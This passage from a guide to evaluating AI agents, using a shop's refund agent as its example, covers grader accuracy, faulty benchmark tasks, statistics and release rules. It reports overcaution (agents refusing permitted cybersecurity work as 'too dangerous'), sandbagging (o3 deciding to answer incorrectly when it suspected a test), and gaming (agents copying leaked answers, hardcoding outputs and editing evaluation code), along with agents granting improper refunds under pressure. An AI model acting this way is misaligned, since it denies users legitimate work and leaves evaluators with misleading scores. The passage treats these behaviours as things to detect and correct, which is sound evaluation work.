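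These percentages are for automatic failures. The method could rarely certify automatic passes, so people still have to review almost every run that looks successful. If the shop automatically failed 300 of 1,000 runs within a 10% budget, at most 30 of them would be good, and its pass rate would be at most 3 points too low. This would save review time without creating any false passes, but the saving shrinks as the agent improves. Across seven datasets, the share of runs that the best grader could decide was roughly proportional to the share that had failed, adjusted for how well an untrained grader could tell good runs from bad.

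The guarantee is also approximate, and Gan and colleagues' simulations support it only for about 20 tasks or more. The shop has only 30 tasks, which would leave few for testing the threshold separately. Until the shop has more tasks, it is safer for people to label a random sample of all the runs and review every run where the grader reports a false promise or returns "unknown".

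## Reading runs to find out whether the score is right

A grader that agrees closely with people can still produce a misleading score. If the test database gives the wrong delivery date for the kettle, a careful agent will refuse the refund, and the grader will correctly report that the expected refund is missing. The fault is in the task, and someone has to read the run to find it. At Anthropic, nobody takes a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some of the runs.

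The table lists common causes of wrong scores, based largely on examples that Kirgis and colleagues collected from published evaluations.

| Cause | Effect on the score | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task | Usually too low | Nearly every agent fails at the same point, or the expected answer contradicts the policy |
| Rigid matching | Too low | The answer is right but differs in form from the reference |
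| Missing tool or package | Too low | Errors such as "command not found", then attempts to work around them |
| Refusal | Too low | The agent declines a step or stops early without explanation |
| Leaked answer | Too high | The agent opens a page or file containing the answer and repeats it |
| Shortcut | Too high | The agent passes in far fewer steps than the work should take, or edits files that the grader uses |
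| Harness defect | Either | Two agents do equally sensible work, but only one gets a usable result |

Missing tools can lower scores considerably. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools account for at least half of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. Accuracy also fell on one benchmark when its instructions to abstain conflicted with a scaffold that encouraged agents to return as much information as possible.

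### Scores that were too low

Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks of the original tau-bench, using runs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones did. They gave two model graders the policy, the run and the expected answer, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Then they checked each task by hand.

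They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the agent's policy, for example by canceling a ticket that didn't qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading, including a cabin upgrade tool that changed only the price. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 (the probability that five runs of a task all succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of less than 2% on the faulty tasks.

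The method could only raise the score. The researchers looked for problems where agents were failing, and their model graders skipped every run that had passed. They could therefore find tasks that were unfairly hard, but not tasks that accepted bad work.

Auditors also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks, and 20 of those were on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two model graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks on that list, but 34% and 27% of the tasks they flagged were sound. A model can flag tasks that may be faulty, but a person should confirm each one before the team removes it.

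In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic credits grading fixes and a less restrictive scaffold, without saying how much each contributed. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's developers, gives the breakdown. Replacing their own scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, which was about two thirds of the total increase, and grading fixes added the other 17 points. Opus 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points higher with the developers' scaffold than with Claude Code.

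The grading faults were small. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range calculated from the results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a rounding difference could make an answer fail. Other tasks had more than one valid interpretation. The developers marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online.

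Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%. Stronger agents reached the right answer more often, sometimes by methods the developers hadn't expected. The shop should therefore reread its failed runs when it moves to a stronger model, even if the tasks haven't changed. It should also apply any correction to every agent it compares. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually checked score only for Opus 4.5, so the other agents' scores may still be too low.

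A fault can even reward the wrong agent. METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, had several tasks in which the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. According to Anthropic, Claude models lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in HCAST, one of METR's task sets, that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, but they don't say whether it was the same fault. The shop would make a similar mistake if its policy allowed refunds through day 30 but its grader allowed them only before day 30. An agent that wrongly refused a customer on day 30 would then pass.

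Revising tasks is a normal part of this work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to a suite of 170 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, easy shortcuts and scoring errors.

Some broken tasks help agents pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. The first, in which AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks. The second, in which five engineers reviewed each task, found 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

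OpenAI describes four kinds of fault. Tests that demand a particular implementation, instructions that leave out a requirement, and misleading instructions can all cause good work to fail. The fourth is a test that covers too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

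The best models' score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may be incomplete work, and others lucky guesses about what the tests required. OpenAI recommended this benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which had its own problems, but has now withdrawn the recommendation.

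### Scores that were too high

Agents can also pass without doing what the task was meant to test. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that found a benchmark's answers in a public dataset, coding agents that returned a fixed answer instead of computing it, and agents that changed the evaluation code to report success. Some of the web agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied the answers.

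METR checks runs for shortcuts in every evaluation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers examine these before METR decides whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs themselves should take about a day.

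A comparison can be wrong even if neither agent took a shortcut. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested two models on a data analysis evaluation, and the newer one scored nine points higher. Before sharing the result with Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the runs. According to Arize, the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared, though Arize doesn't say how much remained. Limiting a query is reasonable, so the defect had probably made the older model's score too low.

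The shop could see the same effect if its harness cut off long tool results. An agent that requested a customer's entire order history might not see the delivery date, while one that requested a single order would. The second agent would then appear better at applying the refund policy only because it had the delivery date.

Finally, a score can correctly report how many solutions pass the tests and still overstate how useful those solutions are. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed code that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each solution. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

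That estimate is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

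Some rejected solutions were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem, so even the functional tests had missed errors. But METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

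### Which runs to read first

If the shop runs its 30 tasks ten times each, it has 300 runs to choose from. Dubois, Kirgis and their colleagues suggest several places to start, and the list below combines their advice with Arize's:

- **Tasks that every agent fails, or that stronger agents fail more often.** The task or its grader may be faulty.
- **Passes with unusually few steps.** The agent may have found a shortcut.
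- **Runs with tool errors, or that ended at or near a limit.** The environment may have stopped an agent that was doing well.
- **Failures on easy tasks by an agent that passes hard ones.** The easy task may contain a trap that nobody intended.
- **Tasks with very different results from run to run.** The instructions may be ambiguous, or the starting state may not be resetting.
- **Runs on either side of the pass mark.** A small grading error could change their verdicts.
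- **Tasks whose results changed between two versions.** The reader should find where the runs diverge and check that the grader treated both the same way.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend sampling runs of different lengths and including extra runs of any rare but important kind. The team should read some runs in full and can read only the beginning and end of others to get through more of them. The sample should also include a few randomly chosen passing runs, because a team that reads only failures will keep finding reasons to raise the score.

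### Searching the logs for one behavior

Reading a few dozen runs can reveal a problem but not how common it is. Dubois and colleagues show how to measure this with Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. They ran each challenge ten times, and the score was unexpectedly low.

They first sampled and read low-scoring runs. In several, the agent had stopped halfway through or declined an important step, often calling it "too dangerous". This narrowed their question from whether they could trust the score to whether the agent was failing because it refused to do the work.

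The study defined two kinds of refusal. In a direct refusal, the agent uses explicit language such as "I'm not able to". In an indirect refusal, it avoids the task by changing the subject or doing something irrelevant.

They then searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways and the phrasing differs between model generations. Keyword search works better for text that doesn't vary, such as standard error messages.

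The next step was a scanner, which is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs. This one was a model grader that sorted runs into four groups:

1. No refusal: the agent made a real attempt.
2. Partial refusal: the agent showed some reluctance but made meaningful progress.
3. Indirect refusal: the agent avoided the task without saying so.
4. Critical refusal: the agent kept refusing and never attempted the task.

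The scanner read whole runs because an agent can refuse at first and comply later. Dubois and colleagues tried it on 10 runs, then on 10 more, and fixed the prompt before using it more widely.

To validate the scanner, the researchers compared its labels with one researcher's labels on 400 runs. The scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it assigned runs to the correct one of the four groups 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner's model, so it isn't clear which one produced these results. Refusals are easier to recognize than many behaviors, so a scanner for subtle shortcuts might do much worse. While checking the results, the researchers also found that some agents had given up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable. Their definition of indirect refusal didn't cover this, so they added it.

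The last step is to relate the labels to the scores. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often the behavior occurs in passing and failing runs. If an agent tried a shortcut 30 times and failed every time, the shortcut didn't raise its score. Suppose instead that a scanner finds refusals in 40 of 400 runs:

| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refusal | 4 | 36 | 10% |
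| Runs without one | 180 | 180 | 50% |
| All runs | 184 | 216 | 46% |

The risk ratio is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, so runs with a refusal passed one fifth as often as the others. If they had passed at the same rate, the overall score would have been 50% instead of 46%. Refusals therefore lower the score by at most about four points if the two groups of tasks are equally difficult. But the agent may refuse mainly on the hardest tasks, where it would have failed anyway. Rerunning the refused tasks with a prompt that explains why the work is permitted would give a better estimate.

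### Objections

Teams can't replace reading runs with better task design, because as tasks get longer, designers can't foresee every route an agent might take. Kirgis and colleagues make this argument, though they agree that a perfectly designed benchmark wouldn't need the reading. CORE-Bench is evidence for it, because its developers had checked every paper by hand and its faults still appeared only when agents became good enough to expose them. Reading runs also helps teams find the tasks that need a better design.

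The shop wants to know how its agent will treat other customers, and two agents with the same results can differ in that. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 sound tau-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. That difference would soon show in a shop whose customers argue more than the simulated ones. Others hold that only results matter and that an unexpected route to success is a sign of ability. It may well be, and the team can record it as such.

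The most practical objection is that scanners make mistakes too, so someone has to check their output, and each check may itself need checking. Reading long runs with a strong model is also expensive, and the same money could pay for more tasks or more runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one behavior in a finished run is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be good at reading logs. They also expect close reading of a few logs to be worth more than extra runs, though they don't test this.

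The better choice depends on what is wrong with the score. More runs reduce random variation, but they can't correct a faulty task, because the agent will keep failing it for the same reason. The checking doesn't have to be endless, because it can stop once a person confirms the scanner's findings in the log. In the tau-bench audit, the researchers spent some time reading the models' false alarms, but these didn't affect the corrected score because people decided which tasks to exclude.

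### When a model suspects a test

An evaluation is supposed to predict what the agent will do in normal use. That becomes harder if the agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. It might take more care than usual, which would raise the score, or deliberately do worse, which would lower it.

Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by Apollo Research, a safety organization, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that performing too well on physics questions would be penalized, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A grader given only the answer could not distinguish that run from one in which o3 never considered underperforming.

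To find runs where a model suspects it is being tested, Dubois and colleagues suggest searching for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay", and for mentions of a purpose such as "safety testing". Their example scanner returns yes, no or unsure, and records whether the suspicion appears only in the model's reasoning. They also recommend comparing the rate in tests with the rate in real use, since a model may also mention tests in ordinary conversations. They still consider how best to detect this suspicion an open question.

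A search can miss a suspicion that the model never writes down or that appears only in reasoning the provider withholds. So a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the shop's agent believed the test was real.

The shop can make the test harder to recognize by removing obvious clues, such as a customer named "Test User" or a tool error that mentions an evaluation. It can also compare the agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in real conversations. If the agent skips the eligibility check in 2% of test runs but in 8% of similar conversations with real customers, the test is a poor guide to how the agent treats customers. The agent may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, or the two settings may differ in some other way. The shop can look for other differences by replaying some of the real conversations in its test environment.

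### When the score also trains the agent

The measurements of graders so far assume that the agent isn't adapting to the grader, but training on the grader's score makes it adapt. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, the grader's score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader passes a certain kind of bad run, training will make that kind of run more likely too.

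Suppose a grader checks 100 refund replies for truthfulness and never fails a good one. Of the 20 bad replies, 18 contain a plain false promise, such as the wrong amount, and 2 contain a vague one. The grader catches 17 of the plain false promises and neither of the vague ones. After training, the agent no longer makes plain false promises. In 9 of those 18 cases it now tells the truth, and in the other 9 it makes a vague false promise instead.

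| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 80 | 89 |
| Bad replies | 20 | 11 |
| Bad replies that the grader passes | 3 | 11 |
| False pass rate | 15% | 100% |
| Score | 83% | 100% |

The agent has improved by 9 points, but its score has risen by 17. The grader's rules haven't changed, but its false pass rate is now 100% because the only mistakes left are the kind it can't detect. Correcting the new score with the old error rates would still give a pass rate of 100%, although only 89% of the replies are good.

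Faults in tasks also become more serious when the tasks are used for training. METR's threshold error gave some models the wrong score in an ordinary evaluation. In training, the same tasks would have rewarded a model for ignoring its instructions, and it might then do so elsewhere. A harness defect like the one Buleandra found would teach an agent to work around the harness.

A team that trains on a grader should therefore measure progress with something the training never used, such as separate tasks with code checks on the final state. People should also label new runs after each round of training, because labels from the old agent's runs won't reveal new kinds of mistake. They should read the runs with the highest rewards most closely, since any trick the training has encouraged will appear in those runs.

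The shop doesn't train its own model, but it can cause a milder form of the same problem by rewriting the agent's prompt until the score goes up. If a new prompt raises the truthfulness score, the team should read some of the replies that now pass and check that the agent has become more honest, not just vaguer. The team should also set aside a few tasks that nobody looks at while editing the prompt.

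## Deciding whether a new version is better

The shop's suite has grown to 50 tasks. The current version of the refund agent passes 35 of them (70%), and a new version passes 40 (80%). Before releasing the new version, the team has to work out whether luck could explain the gain, and whether a plain pass rate is the right measure for its customers.

### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and makes three attempts:

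pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

The agent will almost certainly succeed at least once but probably not all three times. Anthropic recommends pass@k for products where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect reliable behavior every time. A coding agent can write three patches and keep one that passes the tests, so pass@3 suits it, provided the tests can identify a good patch. The refund agent gets only one attempt at each customer's request, so its plain pass rate (pass@1) estimates the share of customers it serves correctly. Pass^k measures how reliably it handles the same request over repeated attempts.

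The team doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate both measures from its runs. If it runs a task m times and c runs succeed, the unbiased estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Ten runs can form 120 different groups of three. If seven of the ten runs succeed, all three runs succeed in 35 of those groups, so pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, is estimated at 29%. All three fail in one group, so pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, is estimated at 99%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 34% for pass^3, but this simpler method overestimates pass^3 on average.

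The team should calculate these values for each task and then average them, because two agents with the same pass@1 can have a different pass^3. An agent that passes every task 75% of the time has a pass^3 of 42%, while one that always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest has a pass^3 of 75%. Real agents fall between these extremes. One coding agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%.

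Runs that never finish should count as failures. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others, so a ranking based only on finished runs could depend on which runs happened to finish.

### How large a gain has to be

Fifty other refund tasks would have given a different pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a suite as a random sample of all the tasks the team might have written. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is then:

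standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a pass rate p of 0.70 on n = 50 tasks, run once each, the standard error is 6.5 points. If the shop had tested each version on a separate set of 50 tasks, the difference between the scores would contain both errors, and its standard error would be √2 × 6.5 ≈ 9.2 points. The scores would have to differ by about 1.96 × 9.2 ≈ 18 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

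The shop ran both versions on the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 31 | 4 |
| Current version fails | 9 | 6 |

Each of the 9 newly passed tasks counts as +1, each of the 4 newly failed tasks as −1, and the other 37 as 0. The average is 5/50, a gain of 10 percentage points, and its standard error is √((13/50 − 0.10²) / 49) ≈ 7.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The new version is unlikely to be much worse, but the team can't yet say that it is better. If the two versions were equally good, the 13 changed tasks would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time. A split of at least 11 to 2 would make chance an unlikely explanation.

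Even this interval may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty in suites with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and they recommend other methods. For example, if an agent passes 30 tasks out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail, while an exact 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from 88% to 100%.

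### More tasks or more runs

If the shop runs each of its 50 tasks ten times, it has 500 results but still only 50 tasks. An agent that misunderstands split payments may fail the split-payment task all ten times, and those failures are evidence of only one weakness. Miller therefore averages the runs of each task first and calculates the standard error from those 50 averages.

The next table uses Miller's example, in which the agent's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

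| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

With 50 tasks, no number of repeats would bring the error below 4.1 points. Treating the 500 results in the second row as 500 separate tasks would give 2.2 points, half the correct figure. Treating similar tasks as independent also understates the error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error. Each pair of shop tasks that differ only in the delivery date should also count as a group.

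Repeats are more useful for comparing two similar versions. The same tasks tend to be hard for both, so pairing their results by task removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that most of the remaining variation was usually between runs, which repeats reduce. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models had to differ by 11 points without pairing for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many repeats.

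Miller's formula for planning a comparison makes the tradeoff explicit:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of tasks, K the runs per task and δ the gain to detect. ω² is the variation in the true gain from task to task, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the run-to-run variation of the two versions. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 95% level. For a gain of 5 points, with success rates spread as in the previous example, the shop would need roughly this many tasks:

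| Runs per task | Versions that moderately agree on which tasks are hard (correlation 0.5) | Versions that strongly agree (correlation 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,310 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 520 | 310 |
| 10 | 370 | 160 |

The team should add repeats while run-to-run variation is the larger part of the sum, and write new tasks when it no longer is. A prompt edit probably leaves the two versions in strong agreement, so repeats will help for longer than after a change of model. But with only 50 tasks and ten runs each, the smallest gain the team could reliably detect is about 9 points, even in the right-hand column.

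Some published error bars include only the variation between runs and leave out the variation between tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain takes 36. Those figures apply to the same 500 tasks, not to new ones. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's published intervals for leaving out the variation between tasks. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6 Astra has 87.4% ±1.8 and Claude Fable 5 has 83.8% ±2.3 on 89 tasks. If those intervals were calculated the way Wang criticizes, they are little help in predicting how the two would rank on 89 other tasks. Including only the variation between runs is right for regression tasks, because the shop wants to know whether the new version broke those particular tasks.

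Lowering the model's temperature doesn't remove the noise, and Miller advises against it because it changes the agent under test. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, one agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0.

### Noise from computing resources

None of these calculations covers a difference between the machines. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on the benchmark under six resource settings, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. Three of the settings show the pattern:

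| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, with a strict limit | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Under the strict limit, the system killed any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even for a moment. Tripling the limit prevented many of these crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. When the limit was raised further, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could now use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large data science libraries for a task that a short program could solve. The memory limit had therefore become part of what the test measured. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

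Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. It recommends giving each task a guaranteed allowance and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Some developers also repair the tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes patches for problems such as rate limits on outside services that the graders relied on.

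A refund agent needs little memory, but a slow model service or an overloaded payment simulator can affect it in the same way. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though they didn't measure the effect. The shop should alternate runs of the two versions on the same machines, so that any slowdown affects both.

### A release rule

The team should write its release rule before it sees the new scores. For the refund agent, the rule could look like this:

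| Check | Blocks the release | Only warns |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions, such as paying before checking eligibility | Any case that a person confirms in the log | A case that nobody has read yet |
| Regression tasks, ten runs each | Three or more failures on one task | One or two failures on one task |
| Whole suite, paired with the current version | The interval includes a loss of more than 10 points | The interval includes zero |
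| Cost and latency | Above a limit set in advance | A rise of more than 20% |
| Tone and brevity | Never | A lower score |

The regression rule allows a few failures because even good agents fail occasionally. If 20 tasks each have a true pass rate of 98% and each is run 10 times, the chance of at least one failure in the 200 runs is 98%, so a rule that allowed none would block almost every release. The chance that at least one task fails three or more times is about 2%. If a task's true pass rate has fallen to 50%, the rule detects the drop 95% of the time.

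Forbidden actions get a stricter rule because a single one can cost the shop money or harm a customer. But if the current version takes forbidden actions more often than the new one, blocking the new one leaves the worse agent in use. The shop should then require a person to approve refunds until a version passes.

The margin is 10 points because 50 tasks are too few to measure small differences reliably. With ten runs per task and two similar versions, the interval would extend about 6 points either way, so a 5-point margin would block many versions that are just as good as the current one. A larger suite would allow a tighter margin. The new version in the example passes this check with a warning, since its interval runs from −4 to +24. That result is enough to justify releasing a version that fixes a known fault or costs less, but not to justify announcing an improvement.

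Software can enforce the rule whenever someone changes a prompt, model or tool. Langfuse offers a check that runs the agent on a fixed version of the suite and blocks the change if a score misses its threshold. Langfuse recommends using tens to low hundreds of tasks for every change and larger tests before releases. But a simple threshold can give the wrong result by chance. An agent with a true pass rate of 92% would miss a 90% threshold on 30 runs about 22% of the time.

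Cost is easier to judge per extra success than per run. Suppose the current version costs $0.10 a run and succeeds 80% of the time, while the new one costs $0.30 and succeeds 84% of the time. Over 100 customers, the shop pays $20 more for four more correct results, or $5 each. This is worthwhile if the employee time needed to repair a failed refund costs $8, but not if it costs $3. For latency, the slowest 5% of runs matter more than the average, because those are the runs where customers give up.

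Whenever a new version appears to score higher, someone should read the runs whose results changed, since a harness defect can produce most of a nine-point lead. If the team tried many prompts, it should also test the best one again on fresh runs. If the tasks vary as in Miller's example and each prompt is run once on each of 50 tasks, the best of 20 equally good prompts would score about 11 points above their average by luck alone.

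### When the grader changes

Scores from two versions of a grader aren't comparable. Suppose the current agent scored 80% with the old grader and the new agent scores 77% with a new one. If the new grader gives the current agent's stored runs 74%, the new agent is 3 points ahead, although comparing the original scores would put it 3 points behind.

The log makes this correction possible without running the agent again, because it contains the grader's input, rubric and decision. The team can update a grader in four steps:

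1. Run the old and new graders on the runs that people have labeled, and compare their error rates.
2. Regrade the stored runs of the current agent with the new grader.
3. Grade the new agent's runs with the same grader and compare the two sets.
4. Keep the old grades, each with its grader's version.

If the new grader needs to inspect the shop's systems, the team also has to restore the database to its state at the end of each run. If the log lacks evidence that a new rubric requires, the team will have to run the old agent again.

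A grader can change even if nobody edits it. In the planted-fault experiment, Hadi Mohammadi reran both graders two months later with the same models on a newer version of the software that runs them. The step-checking grader repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts, but the reply-only grader repeated 289. The record stored with each grade should therefore identify the version of this software as well as the model, prompt and rubric. A team that uses a provider's model can't see such updates, but it can regrade the same 100 runs every month and investigate if the verdicts change.

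### Following the agent into use

Even a well-built suite contains only the requests that the team thought to include. Langfuse suggests running code checks on every sampled live run, using a model grader where a check requires judgment, and sending disagreements and doubtful cases to people.

Live requests have no reference answer, but the shop's checks on required steps and truthfulness don't need one. Code can also recalculate eligibility from the delivery date, for both refusals and payments. In Langfuse, a grader has access only to the span it is attached to, so the team has to copy the tool results into that span first.

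Some mistakes become visible only later, when a customer writes again or disputes a charge, so the shop should link conversations about the same order and update the grade when new evidence arrives. Complaints help explain what went wrong, but Anthropic notes that they are sparse and skew toward severe problems.

An A/B test gives randomly chosen customers the new version and compares their results with everyone else's. It measures what happens to real customers, but it is slow. Detecting a rise in resolved cases from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 conversations per version, so a shop with 200 refund requests a day would have to run the test for two months. The shop should assign versions by customer, so that someone who writes twice gets the same agent. It should also choose the measure carefully, because an agent that refunds everyone would score well on customer satisfaction. Anthropic recommends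 A/B tests for significant changes, after automated tests have caught the obvious faults.

When a live run fails, the team can turn it into a task, reproduce the failure, fix the agent and keep the task as a regression test. As these tasks accumulate, the suite's pass rate will become a less accurate measure of how well the agent serves ordinary customers. The team should number each version of the suite and run both agents on the same version.

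### Alarms for rare faults

A grader that works well on a test set with many faults can raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose Mohammadi's step-checking grader catches 85.7% of faults, as it did in the experiment, and has a false fail rate of 3.6%, the highest rate consistent with its results. If 5% of the shop's live runs are faulty, then out of 1,000 runs:

- the grader flags about 43 of the 50 faulty runs
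- it also flags about 34 of the 950 good ones

Only about 55% of the alarms are real. If the agent improves so that only 1% of runs are faulty, that share falls to about 19%, even though the grader is as accurate as before.

The shop shouldn't reverse a refund or suspend the agent because of one such alarm. A database query can settle many cases, and a person can read the rest. A second model grader is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

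The overall rate of alarms can still be useful. At these error rates, the grader flags about 7.7% of runs when 5% are faulty and 11.8% when 10% are. A sustained rise of that size would justify an investigation, even though nearly half of the alarms at the 5% fault rate are false. The team should first check that the grader hasn't changed.

### Raising an alarm during a run

Grading a run after it ends can't prevent the agent from issuing a wrong refund. A team could have a model score the run after every step and stop the agent if the score drops too low, but each check could also stop a good run. If each check independently had a 2% chance of doing so, 20 checks would stop about 33% of good runs.

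Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn such scores into a test that limits false alarms over the whole run. After each step t, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

M_t = probability of these scores in failing runs / probability of these scores in successful runs

The researchers estimate this ratio from labeled runs. For each step, a simple classifier uses the scores so far to predict g, the chance that the run will succeed. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, then:

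M_t = ((1 − g) / g) × (π / (1 − π))

Suppose 80% of runs succeed, but after the third step the classifier gives this run a 50% chance of success. M₃ is then 1 × 4 = 4, so these scores are four times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

To set the alarm threshold, the researchers take a separate group of labeled runs, keep only the successful ones and record the highest value of M that each reached. They choose a threshold that few of these values exceed, with a margin for the small sample. Because the threshold is based on each run's highest value, it accounts for repeated checking. A few hundred labeled runs were enough in their experiments. With their settings, limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs for the threshold alone, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm.

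Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on six sets of mathematics problems and questions. On one set, with the false alarm limit at 40%, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Stopping whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping early reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

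A shop would want a much lower limit than 40%, and the researchers didn't test customer-support agents. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the labeled ones, so the shop would have to reset the threshold after changing the agent or the scoring model. Even with the guarantee, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, with a 5% false alarm rate and 78% of faults caught, only about 45% of alarms would be real. The shop could have an alarm pause the agent before it calls the refund tool, so that an employee can check the run. A false alarm would then only delay the customer's refund by a few minutes.

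## Using an existing framework or building your own

A vendor can supply software that runs tasks and stores logs, but not the shop's refund policy. The team should therefore decide separately for each layer of the system whether to use a ready-made tool or write its own.

| Layer | What ready-made tools supply | What the shop still has to write |
|---|---|---|
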